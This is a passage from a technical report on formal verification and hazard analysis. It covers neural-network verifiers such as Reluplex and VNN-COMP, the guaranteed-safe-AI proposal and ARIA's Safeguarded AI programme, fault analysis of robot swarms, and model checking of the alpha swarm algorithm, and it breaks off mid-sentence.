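Researchers also built ACAS Xu, a version of the system for unmanned aircraft in which 45 small neural networks replaced a large table. A network has no explicit rules in its code, but it is a mathematical function, so a solver can analyze it.

A typical unit in such a network adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a fixed weight, to get a number z. Its output is y = max(0, z), a function called ReLU. As constraints, this is

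y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and (y = 0 or y = z).

A verifier writes these constraints for every unit, then adds the range of allowed inputs and the negation of the property to be proved. As in bounded model checking, any solution is a counterexample. If no solution exists, the property holds for every allowed input.

Everything except the "or" is linear, and computers solve large sets of linear constraints quickly. But each "or" can double the number of cases, so with 300 units there may be 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Tools therefore compute rough bounds first and split cases only when those bounds don't settle the question.

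Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 2 and adds the outputs of two units, max(0, x − 1) and max(0, 1 − x). The tool has to check that the total never exceeds 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the rough bound on the total is 2, which is too high to prove the claim. The tool then splits the inputs at x = 1. When x is at least 1, the second unit gives 0 and the total is x − 1; when x is below 1, the first unit gives 0 and the total is 1 − x. The total is at most 1 in both cases, so the claim is true. The rough bound was too high because it added the two units' maximums, although the units are never active together. Using separate ranges for the two robots hid the constant gap between them in a similar way.

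In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that delays such splits as long as possible. Each ACAS Xu network had 300 ReLU units. Reluplex proved, for example, that the networks it examined never rate "clear of conflict" as the best advice when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. It also found an input for which a network violated one of the properties the researchers tested.

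These proofs are about a network's advice and do not rule out collisions. A network might satisfy them and still advise a turn too late to prevent a collision. To rule out collisions, a proof must cover both the network and the aircraft's motion over many decisions. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell) describes how researchers do this for a fixed number of steps, by turning the whole question into linear constraints with some whole-number variables. Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable for the systems in that paper.

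### How large the networks have become

Since 2020, developers of verification tools have met in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 sets of problems. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points and a wrong answer cost 150, so guessing did not pay. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on graphics processors and splits cases where the bounds are too loose. The problems covered networks of very different sizes:

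| Network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Controller for a model of a small drone, with a stability certificate | 275 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| Classifier for small photographs (Tiny ImageNet) | 3.6 million |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million |

These are the sizes of the networks that the organisers set as problems, not of those that the tools verified. Size is also a poor measure of difficulty, because a large network is much easier to verify if only one input can vary. The VGG16 problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes in all 150,528 numbers that make up an image. The vision transformers were deliberately shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and they classified only about 60% of their test images correctly.

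Large language models are also transformers. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG16. Ammann wrote in May 2026 that it may not be feasible to find an ordinary proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, even though such a network would be much smaller than GPT-3. She suggests using neural certificates instead. In the competition, the networks that served as certificates or came with them had at most about 4,000 parameters.

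### Why "recognises a pedestrian" has no formula

Faster tools would not make every useful property provable. Proving that a network recognises pedestrians would require showing that it outputs "pedestrian" for every image that shows one, but nobody can define that set of images in terms of pixel values. A pedestrian may be near or far, in a raincoat, in a wheelchair or half hidden behind a van, and these images have no simple numerical feature in common. A formula that picked them out exactly would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the network would be unnecessary. Engineers train networks for this task because they can supply example images even though they can't define the whole set.

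Verifiers usually prove a substitute called local robustness. They take one photograph that a person has labelled "pedestrian" and prove that the network's output stays the same if every pixel value changes by at most a small amount ε. For the vision transformers in VNN-COMP, ε was 1/255 of the full range, or one level on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Such a proof covers a huge number of images, but they all look almost identical to a human. If the pedestrian steps to the left, many pixels change by more than ε and the proof no longer applies. A network that labels every image "pedestrian" would also pass this check on every photograph of a pedestrian.

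Another approach replaces the pixels with a few meaningful quantities. For one problem in the competition, researchers trained a network to generate pictures of a vehicle at a given distance and joined it to a network that estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the requested distance across small ranges of distance and of four other numbers that vary the scene. Because distance is an input, "the vehicle is 20 metres away" can be written as a formula. However, the result covers only pictures that the generator can produce, which may not include a vehicle in fog, and no proof shows that the generated pictures resemble what a camera would record.

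Engineers can sometimes design a system that doesn't need recognition. The warehouse robot's stopping-distance rule, for example, works without it, but depends on the unproven assumption that the scanner can detect people.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this form of assurance to advanced AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee based on three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This is the theorem M ∩ A ⊆ P again, with the world model supplying M and A and the specification supplying P. The guarantee may be weaker than a proof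 of absolute safety, for example an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark supports the idea with the example of a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted the network's algorithm as a Python program, and researchers proved in Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. The program replaces the network, so the network itself does not have to be verified. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and unlike addition, most tasks people give to AI have no exact specification. He still argues that it should be illegal to build AI with general human-level abilities without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them.

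Critics doubt that anyone can build the world models. Physics has reliable equations for a braking vehicle, but there are no comparable rules for a cell, let alone a society. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proposals that depend on predicting biological effects would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He points out that the function of much human RNA is still unknown.

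Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model needs only as much detail as the specification and the use require, and that where it is uncertain it should allow for more than can really happen. This reasoning is sound, and the ACAS X regions rely on it. But the more a model allows for, the fewer actions anyone can prove safe. In ACAS X, with the longest delay, raising the assumed limit on a pilot's vertical acceleration from almost nothing to half of gravity increased the number of unresolvable states from 11.0 billion to 13.5 billion. That increase was tolerable for two aircraft, but a model of human biology that allowed for everything scientists do not know might rule out almost every action, including harmless ones.

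Critics also point out that a guarantee about an AI system that controls machinery depends on the sensors, hardware and surroundings behaving as the model describes, just as the 15-metre rule depended on a dry floor. Ammann proposes monitoring whether incoming observations fit the model while the system runs. This would help if the floor gradually became wet and the change was detected before the vehicle needed to brake hard, but not if the accident were the first sign that the model was wrong.

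The missing specifications may be the hardest problem. Ammann's example of a specification is a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with the system doing nothing. This makes the requirement quantitative, but somebody still has to define "harmful outcome" in the model's variables, and many harms are as hard to define as "pedestrian". Her programme also funds work on how the people affected should take part in choosing acceptable risks, which may make a specification more legitimate but does not supply a formula for it.

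The debate has moved furthest on how much effort proofs take. Defenders expected AI to make proofs easy to produce, and the recent proofs about compiled software, which run to millions of lines, support them. But those proofs concern programs, which can be modelled precisely using a processor's instructions. They do little to answer the objections about biology or the meaning of harm. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety. He argues that developers could not compete if they offered only verified tools instead of generally capable AI.

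### The British programme in 2026

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British government research agency ARIA, is the largest test of these ideas that this report describes. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

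Since then the programme has changed course twice. In November 2025 it cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities. The competition's £18 million went to tools for modelling and proof. The programme then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

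In her plan of May 2026, she concedes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with secure software. One possible demonstration is a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. A firewall suits the method well because the messages it handles have an exactly defined format and its specification does not have to mention injury or disease.

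ARIA's stated reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, and the first round of physical projects continued to its scheduled end. The change therefore doesn't show that the programme tried to verify physical systems and failed. One of the physical project teams interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, theoretical work also continues on supermartingale certificates, the counterparts of barrier certificates for systems that involve chance. ARIA still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications, but the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

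## Identifying the hazards of a robot swarm

A swarm consists of many simple, usually identical robots that act on local information without central command. Its builders have to look for hazards in both the single robot and the swarm as a whole, because robots that are each safe on their own can become dangerous when they interact.

The warehouse robot, which needs 1.05 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second, illustrates this. If it reacts at that distance, it provably never hits anything that stands still. But suppose two such robots meet head-on in an aisle and each reacts when the other is 1.05 metres away. Together they need 2.10 metres to stop, so they collide while each is still moving at about 1.25 metres per second. Both proofs are correct, but they cover only stationary obstacles, and both robots are moving.

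A longer reaction distance would prevent this collision. Other hazards cannot be stated for a single robot. Suppose ten robots correctly stop because a person is near, but together they block a fire exit. Each robot satisfies G(v > 0 → d > 0), the formula for never touching anyone while moving, yet the person cannot get out. Whether the exit is blocked depends on the positions of all ten robots. Yavorskiy (2026), in *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*, uses the term "emergent harm" for cases in which every robot works as designed but the collective result is unsafe.

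### Component failures in a containment swarm

Winfield and colleagues studied a simulated swarm of 30 robots that surrounds an object, which could represent a toxic hazard. Each robot regularly broadcasts its own identity and those of its neighbours over a short-range radio. If a robot loses contact with a neighbour, and too few of its other neighbours are still in contact with that one, it treats this as a sign that it is leaving the swarm and turns back. A robot that senses the object turns back whenever it loses contact with any neighbour. This difference draws the swarm towards the object until the robots surround it. The behaviour is emergent because no robot's program contains an instruction to surround anything.

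FMEA, which starts from component failures, suits such simple robots. The swarm has no central part that could fail, and because the robots are identical, one list of faults covers them all. Winfield and colleagues considered six faults and asked how each would affect five behaviours: staying together, maintaining the radio network, moving to the object, avoiding obstacles and surrounding the object.

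| Fault in one or a few robots | Effect | Behaviours affected |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | Robot holds the swarm back | 3 |
| Radio | Robot gets lost | 5 |
| Avoidance sensors | Robot hits obstacles or the object | 2 |
| Object sensor | None | 0 |
| Control system | Robot gets lost or holds the swarm back | 5 |
| Everything | None, apart from the loss of the robot | 0 |

Of the 30 combinations of fault and behaviour, 15 had no effect, nine had effects that Winfield and colleagues call minor, and six had serious effects. In the serious cases, a faulty robot holds the swarm back. For example, a robot whose motors have failed stays where it is but keeps transmitting, so it anchors the others as they try to stay in contact with it. Complete failure of a robot is among the mildest faults for the swarm, because the dead robot stops transmitting and the others drive round it.

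This ranking measures harm to the task. A robot running into the object counts as a minor effect, but if the object is a leaking drum of chemicals, the collision could seriously harm people nearby. Anyone using such a table for safety has to rank the effects again by who could get hurt.

### Why unwanted emergent behaviour is harder to find

An FMEA examines a system part by part, but no single part of a swarm produces its collective behaviour. Winfield and colleagues conclude that a design error at the level of the swarm can only be an error in the specification of the desired behaviour, such as a contradiction or an omission. This seems too narrow, because the robots' rules may fail to produce the specified behaviour even if the specification is sound and every robot follows its rules exactly. The error is then the designers' belief that the rules would produce that behaviour, and inspecting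 the robot or the specification will not reveal it.

In *Towards Dependable Swarms and a New Discipline of Swarm Engineering* (2005), the same three researchers wrote that no tools existed for establishing that a swarm is safe. They had one result, an upper bound on the area the swarm can cover, but said it proves safety for only one identified hazard.

It is easy to derive a simple bound of this kind. Suppose N robots form a connected network and each radio link spans at most r metres. A chain of at most N − 1 links joins any two robots, so no two are more than (N − 1)r apart. A region in which no two points are more than d apart has an area of at most πd²/4, so the swarm covers at most

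π(N − 1)²r²/4.

For 30 robots with a range of 2 metres, the greatest possible distance is 58 metres and the greatest area is about 2,640 square metres. These limits rule out the swarm spreading across a whole site, whatever the individual robots do.

The bound depends on the network staying connected. Winfield and colleagues call a swarm coherent even if it breaks apart, provided each break lasts less than a fixed time C. During a break, two robots with a top speed of s can move up to 2sC farther apart, so the bound must include this distance. A robot whose radio has failed may leave the swarm altogether, and then the bound no longer covers it. The bound also doesn't rule out any hazard inside the area, such as robots colliding with each other or with the object.

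### Can one falling number give both safety and liveness?

The 2005 paper also contains a more ambitious idea, based on Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to every state of a system. The number falls as the system moves and is lowest where the system should end up, like the energy of a ball that friction brings to rest at the bottom of a bowl. For a robot with a goal to reach and a hazard to avoid, Winfield, Harper and Nembrini proposed

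V = g/h,

where g is the distance to the goal and h the distance to the hazard. V is zero at the goal and grows without limit close to the hazard. They conjectured that a robot designed to keep V falling would be both live, because it reaches the goal, and safe, because it avoids the hazard.

The safety half holds for one robot and one fixed hazard point. Suppose V starts at c and never rises, so that g ≤ ch. Let D be the distance from the goal to the hazard. By the triangle inequality, D cannot exceed the length of the detour through the robot's position, so

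D ≤ g + h ≤ ch + h, and therefore h ≥ D/(c + 1).

Suppose the goal is 10 metres from the hazard, and the robot starts 12 metres from the goal and 3 metres from the hazard. Then c = 4, and the robot never comes within 2 metres of the hazard. In work on moving machines, V − c is called a barrier certificate.

The robot may drive into a hazard wider than that. Suppose a spill extends 2.5 metres from its centre. At the point on its edge between the centre and the goal, 7.5 metres from the goal, V is only 3, which the rule allows. Measuring h from the edge of the spill instead solves this, because V then grows without limit as the robot approaches the edge.

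The liveness half fails even in the simplest case. Suppose the robot starts behind the hazard, on the line that runs from the goal through the hazard. Then g = h + 10 and V = 1 + 10/h. If the robot drives straight away from both, h grows and V keeps falling towards 1, but the robot never reaches the goal. V falls fastest in this direction, so a robot programmed to reduce V as quickly as possible would set off that way. V has to fall at some minimum rate to guarantee arrival. Since V cannot be negative, a robot that starts with V = 4 and reduces it by at least 0.01 per second must arrive within 400 seconds. The designers then have to show that the robot can always keep up that rate.

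With several hazards, h can be the distance to the nearest one. The safety argument still works if D is the distance from the goal to its nearest hazard, but the rule may block useful routes. Suppose the goal lies 10 metres beyond a gap between two hazards that are 2 metres apart. In the middle of the gap, V is 10/1 = 10, so a robot that starts with V = 4 can never go through, even if a metre of clearance on each side would be ample.

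Swarms add a further difficulty because the nearest hazard is often another robot. A robot 6 metres from its goal and 3 metres from a neighbour has V = 2. If the neighbour approaches to within 1 metre, V rises to 6 even though the first robot has done nothing. A rule for one robot can keep V falling only if its neighbours' movements are also restricted, so the proof must again consider the whole swarm.

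The idea also fits the containment task badly, because the object is both the goal and something the robots must not hit. If the goal and the hazard are the same point, V is 1 everywhere, so it cannot fall, and the guaranteed distance D/(c + 1) is zero.

### Does redundancy make a swarm safe?

Researchers often call swarms robust because they contain many interchangeable robots. Winfield and colleagues wrote that fault tolerance comes "for free", without special effort by the designer. If each robot fails independently with probability p, and a single working robot is enough, a swarm of N robots fails with probability pᴺ, which quickly becomes tiny as N grows.

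The same paper gives a reason to doubt that adding robots makes a swarm more reliable. Its second model assumes that one robot with failed motors is enough to stop the swarm. If each robot has a 0.001 probability of motor failure and a 0.1 probability of complete failure, the most reliable swarm has only three or four robots. A swarm of three succeeds 99.6% of the time and a swarm of 30 succeeds 97.0% of the time, because each extra robot is another whose motors could fail and stop the swarm.

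Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, experimented with ten e-pucks, small wheeled robots that had to travel together to an infrared beacon. They used a variant of the alpha algorithm, a simple rule for keeping a swarm together. Each robot could sense whether the beacon's light reached it, but not where the light came from. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this difference moved the group towards the beacon. The method needed at least five robots to work.

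The researchers made robots fail on purpose and measured how long the rest took to leave them behind, with ten runs for each kind of failure:

| Failure | Mean time to escape |
|---|---|
| None (time to travel the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with only its motors dead | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with only their motors dead | 1,279 seconds, in the six runs that succeeded |

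Dead robots made little difference, since times for the same condition varied by two or three minutes, but robots with dead motors held the others back. With two of them, the swarm broke down completely in four of the ten runs, and in the other six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind.

Bjerknes and Winfield then estimated what would happen in larger swarms. If each robot still works after time t with probability q = e^(−t/T), where T is the mean time before a robot fails, the probability that at least k of N robots still work is

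Σ (N choose i) qⁱ(1 − q)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to N.

They estimated from their trials that a swarm can free itself if no more than 10% of its robots have failed, so k = 0.9N. For t they used the time needed to escape from a failed robot. A larger swarm is wider and moves more slowly, which together make the escape time proportional to N, at about 88 seconds per robot. They took T to be eight hours, based on a study of 13 other robots.

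Ten robots then need about 15 minutes to escape, and the formula gives a reliability of about 97%. Forty robots need almost an hour, during which the expected number of failures is 4.6 and the swarm can tolerate only four, so reliability drops to about 50%. A hundred robots need nearly two and a half hours, with 26 expected failures, and have almost no chance of escaping. If robots last eight hours on average, a swarm of 20 is about 90% reliable; if they last 24 hours, a swarm of 70 is equally reliable.

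The exact figures are not very reliable, because the model treats every failure as the worst kind, and Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge that the 10% limit, which they observed with ten robots, may not hold for larger swarms. Still, the trials alone refute the general claim that redundancy makes swarms robust. Redundancy protects this swarm against robots that fail completely, but much less against robots that fail partially. Whether a stalled swarm is also a hazard depends on its task. Stalling hardly matters if the robots are only travelling to a lamp, but it is a hazard if they are supposed to contain a spreading spill.

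Both papers propose something like an immune system, in which robots detect faulty neighbours and isolate them. The simplest version is to switch a faulty robot off, which turns a partial failure into a complete one. O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, simulated this with robots that gather resources while their motors and sensors slowly wear out. Each switched-off robot was replaced but left where it stopped, as an obstacle. Working robots spent longer near these obstacles while getting round them, which made them more likely to fail there too, so the obstacles grew. In an arena with three corridors, switched-off robots sometimes blocked the way completely.

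O'Keeffe's alternative is to send a robot back to base for maintenance before it fails. With ten robots that knew their positions in an open arena, this more than doubled the amount collected, compared with switching robots off when the same fault detector raised the alarm. It did 3% worse than switching them off at the best possible moment. The large gain therefore came mainly from avoiding the detector's poorly timed shutdowns, but early return also leaves fewer dead robots in the way. In a warehouse, a switched-off robot blocking an exit should be listed as a hazard, even though switching it off was meant as a safety measure.

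### A checklist for both levels

*A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) lists ten questions for engineers to answer before they deploy a swarm. Its main example is an imaginary swarm of 100 small floating robots, "bubblebots", that measure pollution in an enclosed harbour and light up to show their readings.

Six of the questions form pairs, one about the individual robot and one about the swarm. These bring out the hazards that come from the machines themselves and from people who attack them:

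| Kind of hazard | Single robot | Whole swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm (questions 5 and 6) | A seabird swallows a robot | Robots gather in one place and damage boats |
| Harm through wrong behaviour (7 and 8) | A disturbed sensor makes a robot show the wrong colour and alarms residents | The swarm misses pollution, or a false alarm disrupts the harbour |
| Attack (9 and 10) | Someone reprograms a robot | Someone adds robots with false readings, or plants a fake pollutant |

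The right-hand column is the checklist's main contribution. Without the second question in each pair, a team that has made every robot small, buoyant and hard to hack might well stop looking for hazards. For example, an attacker who plants a fake pollutant does not need to hack any robot, because every robot accurately reports what it measures.

The first two questions are whether the use is ethical and whether it is legal. They can reveal harm that occurs even when the swarm works perfectly, such as a loss of privacy for people on boats or effects on warehouse workers. Question 3 is whether anyone can analyse a failure afterwards. Without recordings of what the robots sensed and did, a hazard that has already caused an accident may stay off the list. Question 4 is whether users can intervene to prevent unwanted behaviour.

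Hunt and Hauert's answers show why the questions should be considered together. Under question 4, an operator can stop the bubblebots by broadcasting a message, after which they all head to one area of the harbour for collection. Under question 6, robots that all gather in one place are a hazard to boats. The stop command could therefore create this hazard unless the collection area is clear of boats or the robots arrive a few at a time.

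The same difficulty arose at a drone show in Orlando, Florida, in December 2024. The 500 drones followed flight paths planned in advance, so they were a fleet rather than strictly a swarm. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the file with the final flight paths had not reached the drones before take-off. They rose unevenly, and some collided and fell. One flew towards the audience and seriously injured a child. The operator later found that the whole show was rotated by 7 degrees, which put the virtual fence too close to the audience, and that the fence was set to 5 metres instead of the company's usual 1 metre. A search for faulty parts in a single drone would not have found these errors in the set-up of the whole fleet. After the collisions, the pilot considered pausing the show but judged it safer to let the remaining drones finish, given the steps needed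 to pause and the paths they would have to fly. They landed without further incident. Stopping is often the safe choice for one robot, but the hazards of stopping several hundred in the air need a separate analysis.

Hunt and Hauert call their checklist preliminary and say that it is not exhaustive. AERoS, a later process for assuring swarms, goes much further.

### Recent hazard analyses of drone fleets

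Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, apply the methods of civil aviation to a planned search-and-rescue swarm. They give each hazard a maximum probability per hour of flight:

| Hazard | Limit per hour |
|---|---|
| Collision involving several drones | 10⁻⁹ |
| Somebody else takes control of the swarm | 10⁻⁹ |
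| One drone crashes out of control | 10⁻⁷ |
| Loss of the command link | 10⁻⁵ |
| Failure to find the person | 10⁻³ |

They also noticed that one safety measure created a hazard. A drone that loses contact with the swarm returns to base. This is sensible for one drone, but if all of them lose contact, they return at once and might collide. Each drone therefore has its own altitude for the flight home.

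In Giacomossi and colleagues' fault tree, a collision within the swarm requires three events: two drones are on a collision course, the cooperative planning that should separate them fails, and the avoidance system that reacts to nearby objects also fails. But in the proposed design, the planner and the avoidance system run on the same mission computer, which has no backup, so the drone loses both if that computer crashes. The drone's separate safety monitor should then command a safe response, and its neighbours can still avoid it, but the tree should include the computer's failure as a single event that disables both layers. If each layer fails independently in one conflict in a thousand, both fail in one in a million. A common cause that occurs once in ten thousand conflicts makes double failures about a hundred times as frequent. The design exists only on paper, and Giacomossi and colleagues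 leave hardware and flight tests to future work.

STPA is used to look for unsafe commands as well as failed parts. Baumgart and Punnekkat, in *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, consider it essentially suited to static, single systems and say that it cannot deal with emergent behaviour in fleets of cooperating machines. Extensions of the method are meant to fill this gap. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, applied one called STPA-Coordination to sessions in which the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment trained and certified drone operators. It covers nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication and predictability.

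Stensrud and colleagues found hazards in the interactions between participants. Two operators shared the work and swapped roles, and sometimes one could not tell whether the other was giving an order or making a suggestion, which delayed tasks. Alerts such as "new detection" came so often that operators missed some of them. When the drones acted on their own, the operators were unsure which sensor took priority and whether a task would continue. These problems can occur even when every part works, so an FMEA of the drones would probably have missed them. However, the researchers did not report an FMEA of the same sessions for comparison, and their operators controlled at most three drones at a time, too few to show what a large swarm might do.

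## Model checking a swarm, first at a fixed size and then at any size

In the hazard analysis of the containment swarm, a robot with a broken radio got lost. Robots can also get lost when nothing is broken, if the rule meant to keep them together doesn't work. Researchers have used model checking to examine one such rule, the alpha algorithm, first for two or three robots and later for swarms of any size.

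### The alpha algorithm and its requirement

A robot following the alpha algorithm has no information about where the other robots are. It drives forward and regularly broadcasts a radio message, and it counts the robots that reply as its neighbours. If it has fewer than α neighbours, where α is a number the designers choose, it treats this as a sign that it is leaving the swarm and turns back. Once it has enough neighbours again, it turns in a random direction so that the swarm doesn't collapse in on itself.

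A robot is connected if it has at least α neighbours. The requirement is that every robot is connected infinitely often, which for robot i is the formula

G F connectedᵢ.

A robot may lose contact, but it must always regain it. This is a liveness property without a deadline.

A swarm can meet the requirement without staying together. With α = 1, a swarm of four could split into two pairs that never meet again, and every robot would still be connected to another. This cannot happen with two or three robots, because any split would leave at least one alone.

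### Two or three robots on a grid

In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2012), Dixon, Winfield and colleagues checked this requirement with the model checker NuSMV. NuSMV needs a finite number of states, so they replaced the floor with a square grid, 5 × 5 at its smallest. The grid wraps round, so a robot that drives off the northern edge reappears at the southern one and can drive north forever. A robot faces north, east, south or west and moves one square per step. Its radio reaches the eight squares around it, and α is 1, so one neighbour is enough.

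Each robot is either in forward mode, travelling with the swarm, or in coherence mode, trying to get back to it:

| Mode | Connected? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Yes | Drives on |
| Forward | No | Turns round and switches to coherence mode |
| Coherence | No | Drives on |
| Coherence | Yes | Turns left or right and switches to forward mode |

If another robot occupies the square ahead, the robot sidesteps. If both sides are also blocked, it moves back, and if it cannot move back, it waits.

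On the smallest grid, a robot has 5 · 5 · 4 · 2 = 200 possible combinations of position, heading and mode. Two robots therefore have 200² = 40,000 combinations, and three have 200³ = 8,000,000. On an 8 × 8 grid, three robots have about 134 million. Simulations of the alpha algorithm typically use 40 robots, which would have about 10¹⁰⁸ combinations on that grid, so state explosion limits this method to very small swarms. Dixon and colleagues argue that a swarm of two or three is still a useful test because it demands more of the algorithm than a large swarm with a higher α.

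### Four assumptions about timing

The model also has to specify when each robot moves. Dixon and colleagues tried four possibilities:

| Timing | Who moves when | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair asynchrony | One at a time, in any order, as long as nobody stops moving forever | Fails | Fails |
| Non-strict turn-taking | One at a time, each once per round, in any order | Fails | Fails |
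| Strict turn-taking | One at a time, always in the same order | Fails | Fails |
| Synchrony | All at once | Holds | Fails |

They checked two robots on grids from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8 and three robots on 5 × 5 and 6 × 6 grids, and grid size never changed the answer.

Under synchrony, two robots that start in the same direction move together forever. If they start in different directions, they separate, turn back, regain contact and turn at random, and then either move together or separate again.

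With three robots, one can get left behind. In the counterexample, A and B drive north in the same column, with B one row ahead. C starts beside A, in the next column, and heads south. The table gives each robot's row, from 0 in the south to 4 in the north. A robot that drives north from row 4 re-enters at row 0.

| Step | A | B | C | What happens to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Heads south, still connected |
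| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Is out of range |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Has turned round and heads north |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Follows, out of range |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Follows, out of range |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Follows, out of range |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Follows, out of range |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Is back in the situation of step 2 |

C stays two rows behind A, and the radio reaches only one row. Since all three robots drive at the same speed, C never catches up. A and B don't turn back for it, because each has the other as a neighbour, and one neighbour is enough when α = 1. Steps 2 to 7 can repeat forever, so C never regains contact.

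### Is the model at fault, or the algorithm?

A counterexample may come from a simplification in the model, so someone has to compare it with what real robots would do. Dixon and colleagues rejected the failures in which robots move one at a time. Under fair asynchrony, for instance, one robot can take hundreds of steps while another stands still, but real robots move at nearly the same speed.

The failure under strict turn-taking is less obviously unrealistic. Two robots drive north in neighbouring columns, one of them a row ahead. The leader moves first, which puts it two rows ahead and out of range. The follower is now alone, so it turns round and drives south. The leader then does the same. Both now drive south with the former follower in front, never less than two rows apart. Real robots would probably recover. If the leader pulled away because it was slightly faster, it would be behind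 once both had turned round, and would catch up.

Dixon and colleagues had expected an asynchronous model to describe real robots best, but the counterexamples led them to choose a synchronous one. Real robots check for neighbours several times during each movement step, so two robots that lose contact with each other react at almost the same moment.

Real robots can come close to moving in step, so the three-robot counterexample is worth taking seriously. The positive result for two robots is a less reliable guide to real robots, because it covers only pairs that move in perfect step. A safer model would let the robots' timing differ by a small fraction of a step, but none of the four assumptions does that.

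The robots' program must also make these frequent checks. RoboStar, a research group at the University of York, modelled a single alpha robot with explicit clocks and tested eight timing requirements. Seven failed. One required the robot to start listening for neighbours at fixed intervals, and it failed because nothing in the model forced the robot to send its own message promptly. The group then added a deadline for that message to the model.

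The wrap-around grid could produce false results too. On a very small grid, a robot that leaves the swarm in one direction soon meets it again from the other side. Dixon and colleagues therefore used grids of at least 5 × 5 and asked whether each counterexample would still work on an unlimited floor, with the same robots in range of each other at every step. The three-robot counterexample passes this test, because C would still be two rows behind A and three behind B. They also proved that, under synchrony, any counterexample that passes carries over to every larger grid.

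When they changed the radio range to two squares, the property still held for two robots but failed for three. With α = 2, it also failed for three robots, but differently. All three ended up driving north in coherence mode, and none had both of the others in range. The team reproduced the failures in a separate simulation, starting it from the positions and settings in the counterexamples.

The most convincing evidence is that Julien Nembrini had already described the flaw in his 2005 doctoral thesis, based on simulations and experiments with real robots. When a single radio link, called a bridge, joins one part of a swarm to the rest, the robots at its two ends may both have enough other neighbours that they don't react if it breaks. Model checking found the same flaw in a swarm of only three robots, without anyone pointing it out.

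### Every swarm size at once

These results do not show what happens with four robots, or forty. A larger swarm might do better, because a lost robot has more chances of meeting another robot. Checking one size after another can never cover every size.

Let S(n) be the model with n robots, and let φ be a property that mentions m of them. Parameterised model checking asks whether

S(n) satisfies φ for every n ≥ m.

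In 1986 Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved that no algorithm can decide, for every kind of system, whether a property holds at every size. Roughly, n identical parts can act as a computer with n cells of memory, so a question about all n is a question about a computer with unlimited memory, and Turing's argument about the halting problem applies. Methods therefore either work only for certain systems or sometimes fail to finish.

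Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, developed a method that may not finish. It starts from a single abstract model that represents swarms of all sizes. The model tracks the m robots in the property exactly. For the other robots, it records only whether each local state is occupied, where a local state is everything one robot stores about itself, such as its position, heading and mode. Earlier versions of this idea, as *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) describes them, keep a count for each local state instead.

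Suppose a robot is either working or retired, and retired robots never return to work. Any group of such robots, however large, is in one of three abstract states: {working}, {working, retired} or {retired}. These states don't record whether a retiring robot was the last one working, so the model allows "working" either to stay in the set or to disappear from it.

Like the abstract models used for software, this one allows everything the real systems can do and more. A property that holds in it therefore holds for every swarm with more than m robots, but if a property fails in it, the failure may be a false alarm. For example, "somebody is still working" can remain true in the model after every retirement, so the model allows robots to keep retiring forever, which is impossible in a finite swarm.

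To deal with failures, Kouvaros and Lomuscio look for a cutoff, a swarm size c at which the answer is the same as for every larger size:
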